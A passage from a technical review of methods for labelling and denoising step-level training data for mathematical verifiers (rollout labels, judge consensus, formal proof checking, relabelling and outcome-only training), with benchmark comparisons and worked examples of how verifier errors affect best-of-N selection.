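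The 7-billion-parameter verifier that the team released scored 73.5. Its training set probably contained about 1.5 million solutions, the number left when the team applied the same filter to 3 million, compared with about 344,000 in the smaller experiment. Without the filter, enlarging the rollout-labelled set from 860,000 to 3 million solutions had left F1 at about 40. This fits the theory that more data helps only once the patterned errors are gone. But the larger set also included solutions from newer generators, so the labels and the amount of data can't explain all of the improvement.

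The released verifier also beat the 61.2 scored by the judge that filtered its data. On Omni-MATH, it found the first mistake in 55.2% of flawed solutions, compared with the judge's 36.6%, but it passed fewer of the error-free ones (83.0% against 90.9%). A verifier can outperform its judge if the filter removes enough of the judge's errors.

Hard and soft rollout labels gave equal results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. A correct step can get a soft label of 0.4 because the rest of the problem is difficult, which makes it harder to distinguish from a mistaken step.

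Consensus filtering works poorly on solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. Continuations from the mistaken step often reach the right answer too, so the rollout labels tend to mark every step as correct. If the judge flags the mistake, the labels disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses it, the filter keeps the solution with every step labelled correct. The training set should therefore contain few right-answer solutions labelled as flawed.

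Even so, the released verifier found the mistake in 56% of the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a mistake but reach the right answer, while one trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 33%. The released verifier seems to have learned to recognise mistakes mainly from solutions with wrong answers and then applied this to solutions with right ones.

### Many checks by one model

A developer with only one judge can run it several times. In *ScalePRM*, a 32-billion-parameter model checks each solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer. The majority verdict on each step becomes its label. The method then trains the verifier on one written check, picked at random from those whose verdicts match the majority on every step, an approach called step-level consistency.

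Voting on each step can settle disagreements about where the error is, which a vote on the whole solution leaves open. Suppose 14 of the 16 checks mark a solution as flawed, 10 for an error in step 4 and 4 for an error in step 2. A vote on the whole solution shows only that it is flawed. If the method then picks one of the 14 checks at random to locate the error, it will choose step 2 29% of the time. In a vote on each step, step 2 passes by 12 to 4.

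In the earlier comparison of labels, step-level voting beat a single check with the reference answer by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. But the order was the same for verifiers trained to explain each verdict. They scored 65.7 with step-level voting, 63.2 with a single check that used the reference answer, and 59.8 with a single check without it.

Another method had the judge write one check, criticise it, and merge the check with the criticism. This took 3 calls per solution instead of 16 and raised F1 from 63.9 to 65.8, more than half of the gain from step-level voting.

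Voting removes only the errors that vary from one check to the next. In the team's hand-labelled sample, a single check matched the human label on 76% of steps. If every check had an independent 76% chance of being right, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote matched the human label on 89% of steps. Voting removed a little over half of the disagreements, and most of the rest must be steps where the model repeats the same error or the people were wrong.

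Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used repeated checks differently when they trained their generative verifiers. A model wrote several checks of each GSM8K solution, and a program compared the solution's final answer with the reference. Keeping every check whose verdict matches the program's would let in bad checks, because a guessed "Yes" or "No" matches half the time. This filter does the most harm when the program's verdict is misleading. If a flawed solution happens to reach the right answer and seven of ten checks reject it, the filter discards those seven and keeps the three that missed the flaw.

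The team therefore used a solution's checks only if more than half of them agreed with the program. In the example only 30% do, so the whole solution is dropped. This majority rule also catches right answers that the program rejects, perhaps because the model wrote them in an unusual form.

The paper doesn't report results with and without this rule, but it does show that the verifier improved substantially when the model writing the checks was shown another solution that had reached the right answer. This help may weaken the majority rule, because a model shown the right answer may be more likely to approve any solution that reaches it. Its checks would then agree with the program for the wrong reason.

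### Several models and a human audit

Yang and colleagues used three models to label whole proofs as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed, and then had people test the resulting labels.

They then divided the proofs into slices. Each slice held proofs from the same problem source, prompting method and generator, because such proofs tend to have similar labelling errors. People checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, covering about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of its proofs in total, with a minimum of 30. The models' verdicts had to match the human verdicts on at least 75% of the sample in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The team discarded the whole slice if it failed any round.

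The models had reached a unanimous verdict on every proof that people checked, yet 12 of the 30 slices failed. Even in the slices that passed, people disagreed with 5.7% of the labels. Five independent judges who were each wrong 20% of the time would be wrong on only 0.1% of the proofs they all agreed on, so the models clearly shared many of their errors. Three of the five votes came from one model.

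The true error rate in the accepted slices is probably somewhat higher than 5.7%, because the team used the same checks to select the slices and to measure their accuracy. A slice that barely passed, with 27 matches in 30, could have a true agreement rate as low as 79%. Some discarded slices were probably good enough to keep, because with a sample of 30, a slice whose true agreement rate is 90% would fail the last round about 35% of the time.

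The audit took under 100 hours, while the team estimates that labeling the whole training set by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The audit's main advantage over adding another model is that people can expose errors that all the models share. It can't correct individual labels, though, so any errors in an accepted slice go into the training data.

The team's 32-billion-parameter verifier judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on the team's human-labelled test, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini, two of the models that had supplied the labels, scored about 75%. The verifier scored 81.3% on the separate Open Proof Corpus, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. The team didn't train a verifier on unanimous labels without the human audit, so it isn't clear how much the audit contributed.

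### Solutions written for a proof checker

A proof checker doesn't make the same mistakes as language models, but it can check only formal statements. Kamoi and colleagues had models write solutions formally from the start, so the solutions didn't need to be translated. For a word problem, the stated conditions become premises and a proposed answer becomes the claim to prove. A model writes a proof of that claim, and Isabelle checks each step. If Isabelle can't read the solution's format, the model tries again.

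The labels are exact only for the formal version of the problem. Suppose the formal premises of the earlier club problem left out the 8 tickets the club gave away. Isabelle would then accept a proof that the club takes in $48, since 24 × 2 = 48. The proof would be valid, but the label would mark a wrong answer to the original question as correct.

Kamoi and colleagues trained verifiers on 40,000 formal steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on reasoning in ordinary prose. They measured how often a verifier scores a correct ProcessBench step above a wrong one. Training raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. When the verifiers chose among seven solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by less than two points for each model. Training the Llama model on a quarter of the data gave similar results on this selection task.

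They suggest that the skill carries over because the verifier's output is the same, "correct" or "incorrect", whether the step is formal or in prose.

In these mathematics tests, the team compared each verifier only with the same model before training. The results show that training on formal labels helps, but not that it helps more than training on rollout or human labels would. The team did test other verifiers outside mathematics. On three reasoning tasks, such as sorting words, its Qwen verifier averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.1% for the Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K and 69.7% for the model without verifier training. The team's verifier therefore gained only 1 point over the untrained model, while the PRM800K verifier scored 2.6 points below it. The PRM800K verifier had also started from a different model, one specialised in mathematics, so the labels may not explain the whole difference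 between the two verifiers.

Exact labels can also make a verifier too strict. In one MATH solution, a step in the search for a whole number rounded 245/45, or 5.444…, to 5.44. The rounding did not affect the answer, but training lowered the verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Prose proofs with a formal twin

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got labels for prose by using proofs in which each sentence is paired with a formal version written for Lean. For example, one sentence explains that a + b + c is positive because a, b and c all are. Its formal version states that a + b + c > 0 and names a Lean routine that can prove it.

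The main difficulty is that a formal step can fail even when the mathematics is right. For example, the model may have rewritten an equation in the wrong direction or relied on an automatic routine that can't prove the claim. The model that reviews the failures sorts them into six mathematical classes and four formal ones.

Claude Opus 5 audited these labels without seeing them. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, it read 30 rejected steps from each of six classes:

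| Reason given for the failure | Rejected steps that the auditor found sound |
|---|---|
| Formal: rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Formal: misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: misuse of automation | 23 of 30 |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality | 13 of 30 |

The team therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in a formal class. This made the labels much more accurate, but the auditor still found 43% of the rejected steps in the two biggest mathematical classes sound. If that rate held for all 4,264 remaining proofs labeled incorrect, about 1,850 of them would have a sound step marked as the first mistake. The true number may be lower, because the auditor was a Claude model and may have overlooked the same mistakes as the Claude models that wrote the proofs. Still, "correct" labels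 in this dataset appear far more reliable than "incorrect" ones.

The wording of a proof can also reveal its label. Some failing sentences contained words that pointed out the error, such as "unjustified", and a verifier could have learned to look for those words. The team removed such proofs, which had made up 55% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier generation method but only 2% of those from the final one.

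To test the data, the team trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the team's own labels and another on PRM800K, using the same method and 500 updates for each. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean-checked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own held-out proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
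| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean-checked data gave the best results on four of the five benchmarks but hardly improved the ProcessBench score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in convention: their labels count any step without a justification as wrong, while ProcessBench counts a gap as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Consistent with this, the verifier increasingly flagged steps before the one that people had marked during a longer training run. But sound steps wrongly labelled as incorrect could have the same effect, and the team hasn't checked which explanation is right.

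The researchers also caution that the four wins may not come from better labels. Their training data consists of proofs, as do Hard2Verify, IMO-GradingBench and their own test, while PRM800K consists of problems with short final answers. They didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary judge, which would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the proofs. Their own test comes from the same procedure and generators as the training data. Claude made all the mistakes in the training set, so a verifier trained on it may be worse at catching mistakes by other models or people.

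### What filtering throws away

Filters that keep only solutions with matching labels tend to discard hard problems, because labels disagree more often on them. Suppose two labelling procedures each find the first mistake 90% of the time on easy problems and 50% of the time on hard ones. If their errors are independent and rarely fall on the same wrong step, they agree on about 81% of the easy solutions and 25% of the hard ones. Filtering would then turn a dataset that was half easy and half hard into one that is about 76% easy.

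This doesn't seem to have done much harm in the Qwen data. The released verifier had an F1 of 66.3 on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, compared with 44.3 for the verifier trained on PRM800K. The filter started with so many solutions that plenty of hard ones may have survived. A developer with a small dataset has fewer hard solutions to lose, and could compare the mix of difficulty before and after filtering to see what was removed.

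The Lean-checked data has a similar problem with correct proofs, because a proof counts as correct only if Lean accepts every step. About three quarters of the proofs from its harder main source are incorrect, while 94% of those from the other main source are correct. A verifier could therefore do well by recognizing the source from the style of the problem and guessing that source's more common label. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer label within each source until the labels were balanced. But repeating a few hundred proofs doesn't add new kinds of mistakes.

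Filtering out the formal failures also removed some real errors. Misapplying a theorem is a common error in prose proofs, and the auditor didn't accept 4 of the 30 rejected steps in that class. A developer could have a person or a stronger model review discarded proofs of this kind and put the real errors back. The same approach would suit solutions on which rollouts and a judge disagree.

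## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A developer can keep doubtful solutions in the training set, rather than filter them out, and change how much the verifier learns from each label. Alternatively, they can train a verifier that needs no step labels.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the cut-off

The simplest choice with rollout labels is between soft and hard labels. A soft label records the fraction of a step's continuations that succeeded, while a hard label marks the step correct if the number of successes reaches a cut-off.

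Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that hard and soft labels did equally well on ProcessBench before consensus filtering of the team's 3 million solutions, and that hard labels did better afterwards. In best-of-8 selection, hard labels led slightly before filtering, at 65.5% against 64.4%, and their lead grew afterwards.

They blame both the soft labels' dependence on the difficulty of the rest of the problem and the small number of continuations. With eight continuations, a soft label has a standard error of 0.18 if the true chance of success is one half.

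The filter probably helped hard labels more than soft ones. It uses the rollouts only to locate the first step with no successes, so a sound step with three successes in eight can pass with a correct hard label of 1, while its soft label is still 0.375. Some of the difference could also come from the loss, since the team trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error.

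For hard labels, a cut-off of a single success worked best on the unfiltered data, and the binomial distribution suggests why:

| Completer's chance of success from the step | Average soft label | Marked correct if 1 of 8 succeeds | Marked correct if 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 98% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 57% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 0% |

With the lowest cut-off, a sound step is nearly as likely to be labelled correct when the completer solves the problem from there 40% of the time as when it does so 90% of the time. With a cut-off of four, most sound steps with the 40% rate become negative examples. The lowest cut-off also accepts more than half of the mistakes that the completer repairs 10% of the time, but in the Qwen data this evidently did less harm than rejecting sound steps.

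Other teams prefer soft labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics problems with images, argues that a sound step in a visually complex problem can have a low success rate, so a cut-off may mark it wrong. This is a good argument against a high cut-off but a weaker one against the lowest, which a single success satisfies. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues that uncertain steps do little damage because soft labels near 0.5 have little effect on training. That is true only while the verifier is also uncertain. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on a step's raw score is proportional to $r-y$, the verifier's score minus the label. If the verifier scores a sound step at 0.95, a label of 0.5 pushes the score down nine times as hard as a label of 1 pushes it up.

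Labels between soft and hard may work better than either. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) uses a setting that adjusts labels gradually from soft to hard. It found that hard labels were too noisy and that labels close to plain soft ones performed poorly, and it suggests using harder labels on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. This makes sense, because success rates on difficult problems are low even after sound steps.

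Positive labels that rest on one or two lucky continuations are still a problem. Li, Huang and colleagues argue that such steps act like negative examples with the label reversed. In their model, a step that an ideal verifier would score at $q$ produces a gradient whose average squared size is proportional to

$$q(1-q)(1-4\eta)+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that its label is flipped. At $\eta=25\%$ the first term disappears, and a step with an obvious verdict disturbs training as much as a doubtful one. But their verifiers also got worse when they required three successes, which turned the doubtful positives into negatives. It may be better to soften these labels than to reverse them.

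*GenPRM* (2025) measures how a step changes the chance of success, as the advantages in Jia and colleagues' theorem do, but expresses the change as a ratio. It divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and marks the step correct if the result is above a threshold. The ratio is as noisy as an advantage. With eight continuations, a drop from two successes to one gives a ratio of 0.5 and could easily be chance.

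### SCAN: softening the labels near a detected mistake

Ding and colleagues designed SCAN around their finding that rollout labels are most accurate on problems the completer usually solves. It has four steps:

1. A small model attempts each problem 64 or 128 times. The method keeps problems on which its success rate is high.
2. Solutions with the right answer become positive examples, with every step marked correct and no continuations sampled.
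3. For solutions with a wrong answer, the same model samples eight continuations from each step in turn, and stops at the first step from which all eight fail.
4. That step gets the label 0. The two steps before it get soft labels, and any earlier steps get the label 1.

The soft label is

$$\hat y=\min\left(\frac{c}{s},\,1\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of continuations that succeed from the step and $s$ is the model's success rate on the whole problem. If the model solves the problem 60% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time from a certain step, the label is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A stronger model with rates of 90% and 45% would give the same label, so the division makes labels from different completers more comparable.

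SCAN softens the steps just before the detected mistake because the completer often repairs the real mistake and fails only a step or two later. Suppose a model solves a problem 75% of the time, and a solution to it goes wrong at step 5:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (mistake) | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
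| SCAN label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ratio used by *GenPRM* | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 |

The hard label marks the mistake correct, while SCAN's label is close to 0. But SCAN also gives the sound fourth step only 0.5.

Labelling this way takes about 6% of the computing that ordinary rollout labelling does, because the completer is small, solutions with right answers need no continuations, and every solution that gets continuations ends up in the training set. Ding and colleagues also used two larger completers for the full set of 197,000 samples, which took 374.5 GPU hours.

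Their main result is a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when it is only prompted to judge solutions, so the rise includes whatever gain comes from training it as a verifier at all. The Qwen team had already raised the same model to 40.1 by training it on 860,000 solutions with ordinary rollout labels.

The comparison with PRM800K also uses this base model, though not the same solutions:

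| | SCAN, 197,000 samples | PRM800K, 264,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, F1 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH, F1 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench, F1 | 45.9 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH, F1 | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Average F1 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| OlympiadBench, sound solutions passed | 47.8% | 87.3% |

SCAN's lead comes from grade-school problems. On olympiad problems, it finds more of the mistakes than the verifier trained on human labels, but it rejects more than half of the sound solutions. One likely reason is that SCAN trains only on problems that fairly small models usually solve, so its training data includes few sound solutions to hard problems.

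A smaller experiment gives a better estimate of what the denoising adds. Ding and colleagues combined rollout labels with QwQ-32B's verdicts and trained two verifiers on 100,000 samples each, one with SCAN's denoising and one without. Denoising raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8 and best-of-8 accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%. The two verifiers probably still trained on different solutions, because SCAN chooses its problems.

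Without denoising, the verifier soon overfitted to the wrong labels. Softening the labels and dividing by the success rate each improved both test scores. Softening only the two steps before the detected mistake worked better than using all hard or all soft labels, although the team seems to have chosen the two-step distance using the same benchmarks it reports. Making more attempts per problem, to measure the success rate more accurately, also helped when the training set stayed at 30,000 samples.

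Ding and colleagues also used the human labels in ProcessBench to estimate how much SCAN reduces label errors. The share of noisy samples fell from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama one. They don't explain how they counted softened labels, and much of the drop may come from leaving out hard problems.

SCAN marks every step correct in solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, a limitation the team acknowledges. In a check of 60 flawed solutions, its verifier caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept.

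### Discarding repairs, then replacing disputed labels

SCAN lowers the label of a step that the completer sometimes repairs. Xie and colleagues instead use a 7-billion-parameter judge in their first stage to reject continuations that succeed only by revising the step being labelled. This label correction raised average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3.

Besides looking for revisions, the judge is instructed to decide whether the step "is actually correct" and to accept it only if it is logically sound and the continuation doesn't have to fix it. The first-stage label is therefore partly the judge's own assessment, with the continuation as a hint. Ding and colleagues tested the same judge alone on ProcessBench, where it scored 36.8, so the combination trained a better verifier than either source would suggest.

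The second stage is meant for the errors that this correction can't reach, sound steps from which every continuation fails. Xie and colleagues train a verifier on the corrected labels and have it score every step in its own training data. Where its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score becomes the new label:

$$y_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y|>\delta\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

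They then train again on the new labels and repeat the process, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A step labeled 0 with a score of 0.8 gets the label 0.8 in the first round. A step labeled 1 with a score of 0.85 keeps its label until the last round.

After three rounds, F1 had risen from 44.3 to 57.4, though the accuracies in the paper imply a smaller gain of about 11 points. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting.

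The gain from relabelling was not quite where expected. If relabelling mainly corrected the labels of sound steps that had been marked wrong, the verifier should have accepted more sound solutions.

| | Flawed solutions, before and after relabelling | Sound solutions, before and after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% → 65.5% | 94.5% → 95.1% |
| MATH | 41.9% → 55.2% | 78.5% → 79.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.5% → 35.8% | 61.2% → 60.5% |
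| Omni-MATH | 20.8% → 32.9% | 55.7% → 61.9% |

Most of the improvement was in finding mistakes. Rescued steps could still account for some of this improvement, because a verifier that rejects a sound step before the real mistake also fails to locate that mistake. But on OlympiadBench, the verifier rejects as many sound solutions as before.

These scores don't show whether SCAN or relabelling is better, because the two teams started from different models and trained on different solutions. Ding and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Xie and colleagues used the base version.

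### When a verifier relabels its own data

A verifier that corrects its own training labels may only reinforce its own errors. Suppose it has learned to give low scores to an unusual but valid algebraic shortcut. It will replace the correct labels on these steps with its low scores, removing the training signal that could have corrected the error.

Relabelling helps if the verifier is usually right when it disagrees with the label. Suppose the verifier is right about 80% of steps, the labels are right about 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38% of steps, and the verifier is right in 63% of those cases, so replacing the labels corrects more of them than it makes wrong. But the verifier was trained on these labels, so its errors aren't independent of theirs. If it has learned a pattern in the label errors, it agrees with those wrong labels and relabelling doesn't change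 them. Relabelling therefore works best on scattered errors, which do the least lasting damage.

Using the verifier's score as the new label, rather than rounding it to 0 or 1, limits the harm. When the label equals the score, training on that step pushes the score neither up nor down, so the verifier doesn't become more confident by training on its own output. However, at a threshold of 0.1, the verifier replaces every positive label on a step it scores below 0.9. By the last round, its scores may have replaced most of the labels that were hard to fit.

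The rise to 57.4 on human-labelled solutions is the main evidence that the 7-billion-parameter verifier wasn't just confirming its own mistakes. Relabelling also raised the average F1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from 32.4 to 39.0, but its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell slightly on both flawed and sound solutions. If the smaller verifier were confirming its own mistakes, its accuracy would be most likely to fall there, where its judgement is weakest, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

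Xie and colleagues compared their labels with human ones only after the first stage, so it isn't clear whether replacing labels made them more accurate. They also didn't train a verifier for the same number of extra rounds on unchanged labels to test whether extra training alone explained the gain. It probably didn't, because Ding and colleagues found that repeated passes over rollout labels quickly led to overfitting.

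When a model trains on problems without reference answers, it can be rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, which may be wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) proves that in such cases, rewards proportional to each answer's frequency are closer to the truth than all-or-nothing rewards, but only if the right answer is common enough. The proof rescales rewards to a common mean and spread, which makes the two kinds of reward identical when there are only two possible answers, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The result therefore gives no reason to expect that soft labels will protect a verifier.

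### Training on final verdicts alone

A generative verifier can be trained without step labels, which avoids the problem of wrong ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to write a check of a solution, then a label for each step, and finally a verdict on whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the final-answer label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels the model wrote.

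For each solution, the model writes several checks. Each check earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and its advantage is that reward minus the group average. If three of eight checks reach the right verdict, those three get an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and the other five get −0.375. The advantage applies to every word in the check, including the step labels. Checks that find the real mistake are more likely to end in the right verdict, so training should favour them.

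Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning do less harm here than in ordinary training on final-answer labels. The model can mark a step wrong and still predict that the answer is right, and the label contradicts neither judgment. But if the model marks the flawed step and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong, it gets no reward.

All the verifiers in the table started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV are older methods that derive step scores from a model trained on final-answer labels.

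| Training | Labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted as a judge | none | 63.8 |
| SCAN | rollouts | 61.7 |
| ImplicitPRM, 3,200 solutions | final answers | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM, 197,000 solutions | final answers | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV, 3,200 solutions | final answers | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | final answers | 45.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts, 3,200 solutions | final answers | 77.7 |

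The fairest measure of the new method is its 13.9-point gain over prompting, because its 16-point lead over SCAN also reflects the difference between a verifier that reasons in words and one that only outputs a score. SCAN did slightly worse here than prompting the untrained model, although it had nearly tripled the score of an older model that judged poorly when prompted. The reasoning version of the same Qwen model rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Ding and colleagues' speed tests show that writing out checks is much slower. On the same four GPUs, their scoring verifier judged 44 solutions a second, while a reasoning model of similar size judged one every two seconds.

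To check whether the model had simply become better at mathematics, Fan and colleagues trained another copy by reinforcement learning to solve problems. This copy did better than the verifier on two sets of competition problems, but its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8.

Their theoretical argument concerns how much the written check must reveal about the steps. Let $R$ be what the model has worked out on reading the solution, before it writes anything, and $Z$ the check it writes. Let $\mathbf Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ whether the answer is right, and $P_e$ the share of wrong verdicts. Then

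$$I(Z;\mathbf Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid\mathbf Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the check adds about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check. The second is the uncertainty that wrong verdicts leave, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if all the step labels were known. If both outcomes are equally likely before the check (1 bit), 10% of verdicts are wrong (0.47 bits) and the third term is 0.1 bits, the check adds at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

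This guarantee is weak. The outcome has only two values, so the bound cannot exceed one bit, but locating the first mistake in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. A check that detects a mistake without locating it could satisfy the bound. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model learns to locate the mistake.

The terms help explain when the method should fail. If the model can guess the outcome without checking, the first term is small. If training doesn't reduce wrong verdicts, the second stays large. The third is large when correct steps don't ensure success, as in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns and can fail by omitting a necessary action. On a benchmark of such tasks, accuracy in finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models.

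The last condition is that the model can already check solutions step by step in writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts quickly improved, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It may have learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. When Fan and colleagues had the Qwen3 model output labels without a written check, training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points and made its verdicts worse. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the written checks start to get shorter. Neither signal requires step labels.

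A verifier may also contain information about a mistake that is missing from its output. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies verifiers that judge whether a formal version of a problem matches the original. It reports that when a verifier is trained only to detect mismatches, its gradients also reveal where the mismatches are.

Written checks also need to be read, because F1 does not measure whether they explain a mistake correctly. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the instruction-tuned verifier's checks of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The verifier had located the first mistake correctly in 47 solutions but had explained it correctly in only 38.

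### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

Training on verdicts helped much less in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026). There the verifier gives a verdict and written feedback, and a generator uses the feedback to revise its solution, for up to 20 rounds. Both were Qwen3-8B, and the problems were ones that the model solved less than 20% of the time or never. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts raised the final accuracy marginally.

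The result may differ from Fan and colleagues' because the two teams used different measures, and useful feedback requires more than locating a mistake. The choice of problems could also matter, because if 95% of the solutions are wrong, the outcome carries only 0.29 bits of uncertainty and a verifier can do well by rejecting nearly everything. This is the first of Fan and colleagues' conditions for failure, although neither team tested this explanation.

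Wu and Raghunathan get a richer training signal from a teacher, a second copy of the model that sees a reference solution alongside the one it is judging. Comparing two solutions is easier than finding a flaw unaided. The verifier writes its own feedback without seeing the reference, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would assign to each next word. Training also rewards correct verdicts. Imitating feedback the teacher had written brought no gain, perhaps because the verifier then never practised continuing from its own words.

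The model teaches itself, but the reference solution adds outside information, so this is less circular than relabelling. On the problems the generator sometimes solved, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On those it had never solved, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice as high as with the untrained verifier. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained the same way did almost as well on the first group, at 26.4%.

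To measure the effect of feedback alone, the researchers gave the generator true verdicts in every case and changed only the comments. On the first group, the untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

The feedback can still be wrong when the verdict is right. In one problem, a watch that loses time is set at 1 p.m. on March 15 and later shows 9 a.m. on March 21. The trained verifier correctly rejected a solution, but it called the solution's elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

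## What happens when the verifier selects answers or trains a model

Choosing the best of many solutions and training a generator with reinforcement learning both favor solutions with high verifier scores. These include bad solutions that the verifier overrates, so its mistakes affect both uses more often than a test on random solutions would suggest.

### Choosing from more and more solutions

Suppose that 2% of a generator's solutions to a hard problem are right, and that another 0.1% are wrong but score higher than any right one. The verifier ranks all the other wrong solutions below the right ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N solutions include at least one right one and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

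$$0.999^N-0.979^N$$

| Solutions sampled | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a right one | 2% | 18% | 79% | 67% | 37% |

Sampling more solutions helps up to about 150, because it makes the right answer more likely to be among them. Beyond that, it mainly adds solutions that the verifier overrates. This verifier misjudges only one solution in a thousand, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal its weakness.

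Cobbe and colleagues found such a peak on GSM8K. The accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also tried a majority vote among the top-scoring solutions. Voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions per problem, and voting among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Voting protects against a single overrated solution, but not against a wrong answer that many overrated solutions share.

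Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM's lead over both the ORM and majority voting widened as the number of solutions grew, in a test with 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. Combining its scores with voting didn't noticeably help.

The way they collected labels may explain this. PRM800K consists largely of convincing wrong answers, the kind that best-of-N selection would pick by mistake. But this verifier was also much larger than the one in the GSM8K experiment and was trained on step labels, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

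A verifier that selects well from a few solutions may not select well from many. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. They cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a verifier can reach with unlimited sampling depends on how it behaves at the strictest cut-offs, where it accepts almost no wrong solutions. Tests with few samples can't measure this.

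A PRM can also choose among possible next steps while the generator is still writing. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team sampled eight next steps at a time and kept the one with the highest score. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, this solved 66.6% of problems, compared with 66.5% when an ORM of the same size chose among eight whole solutions. Uesato and colleagues found that step-by-step selection gave 1 to 2 percentage points more wrong answers than choosing among whole solutions. One difficulty is that a correct step may not help solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models, which predict success, may suit this kind of search better.

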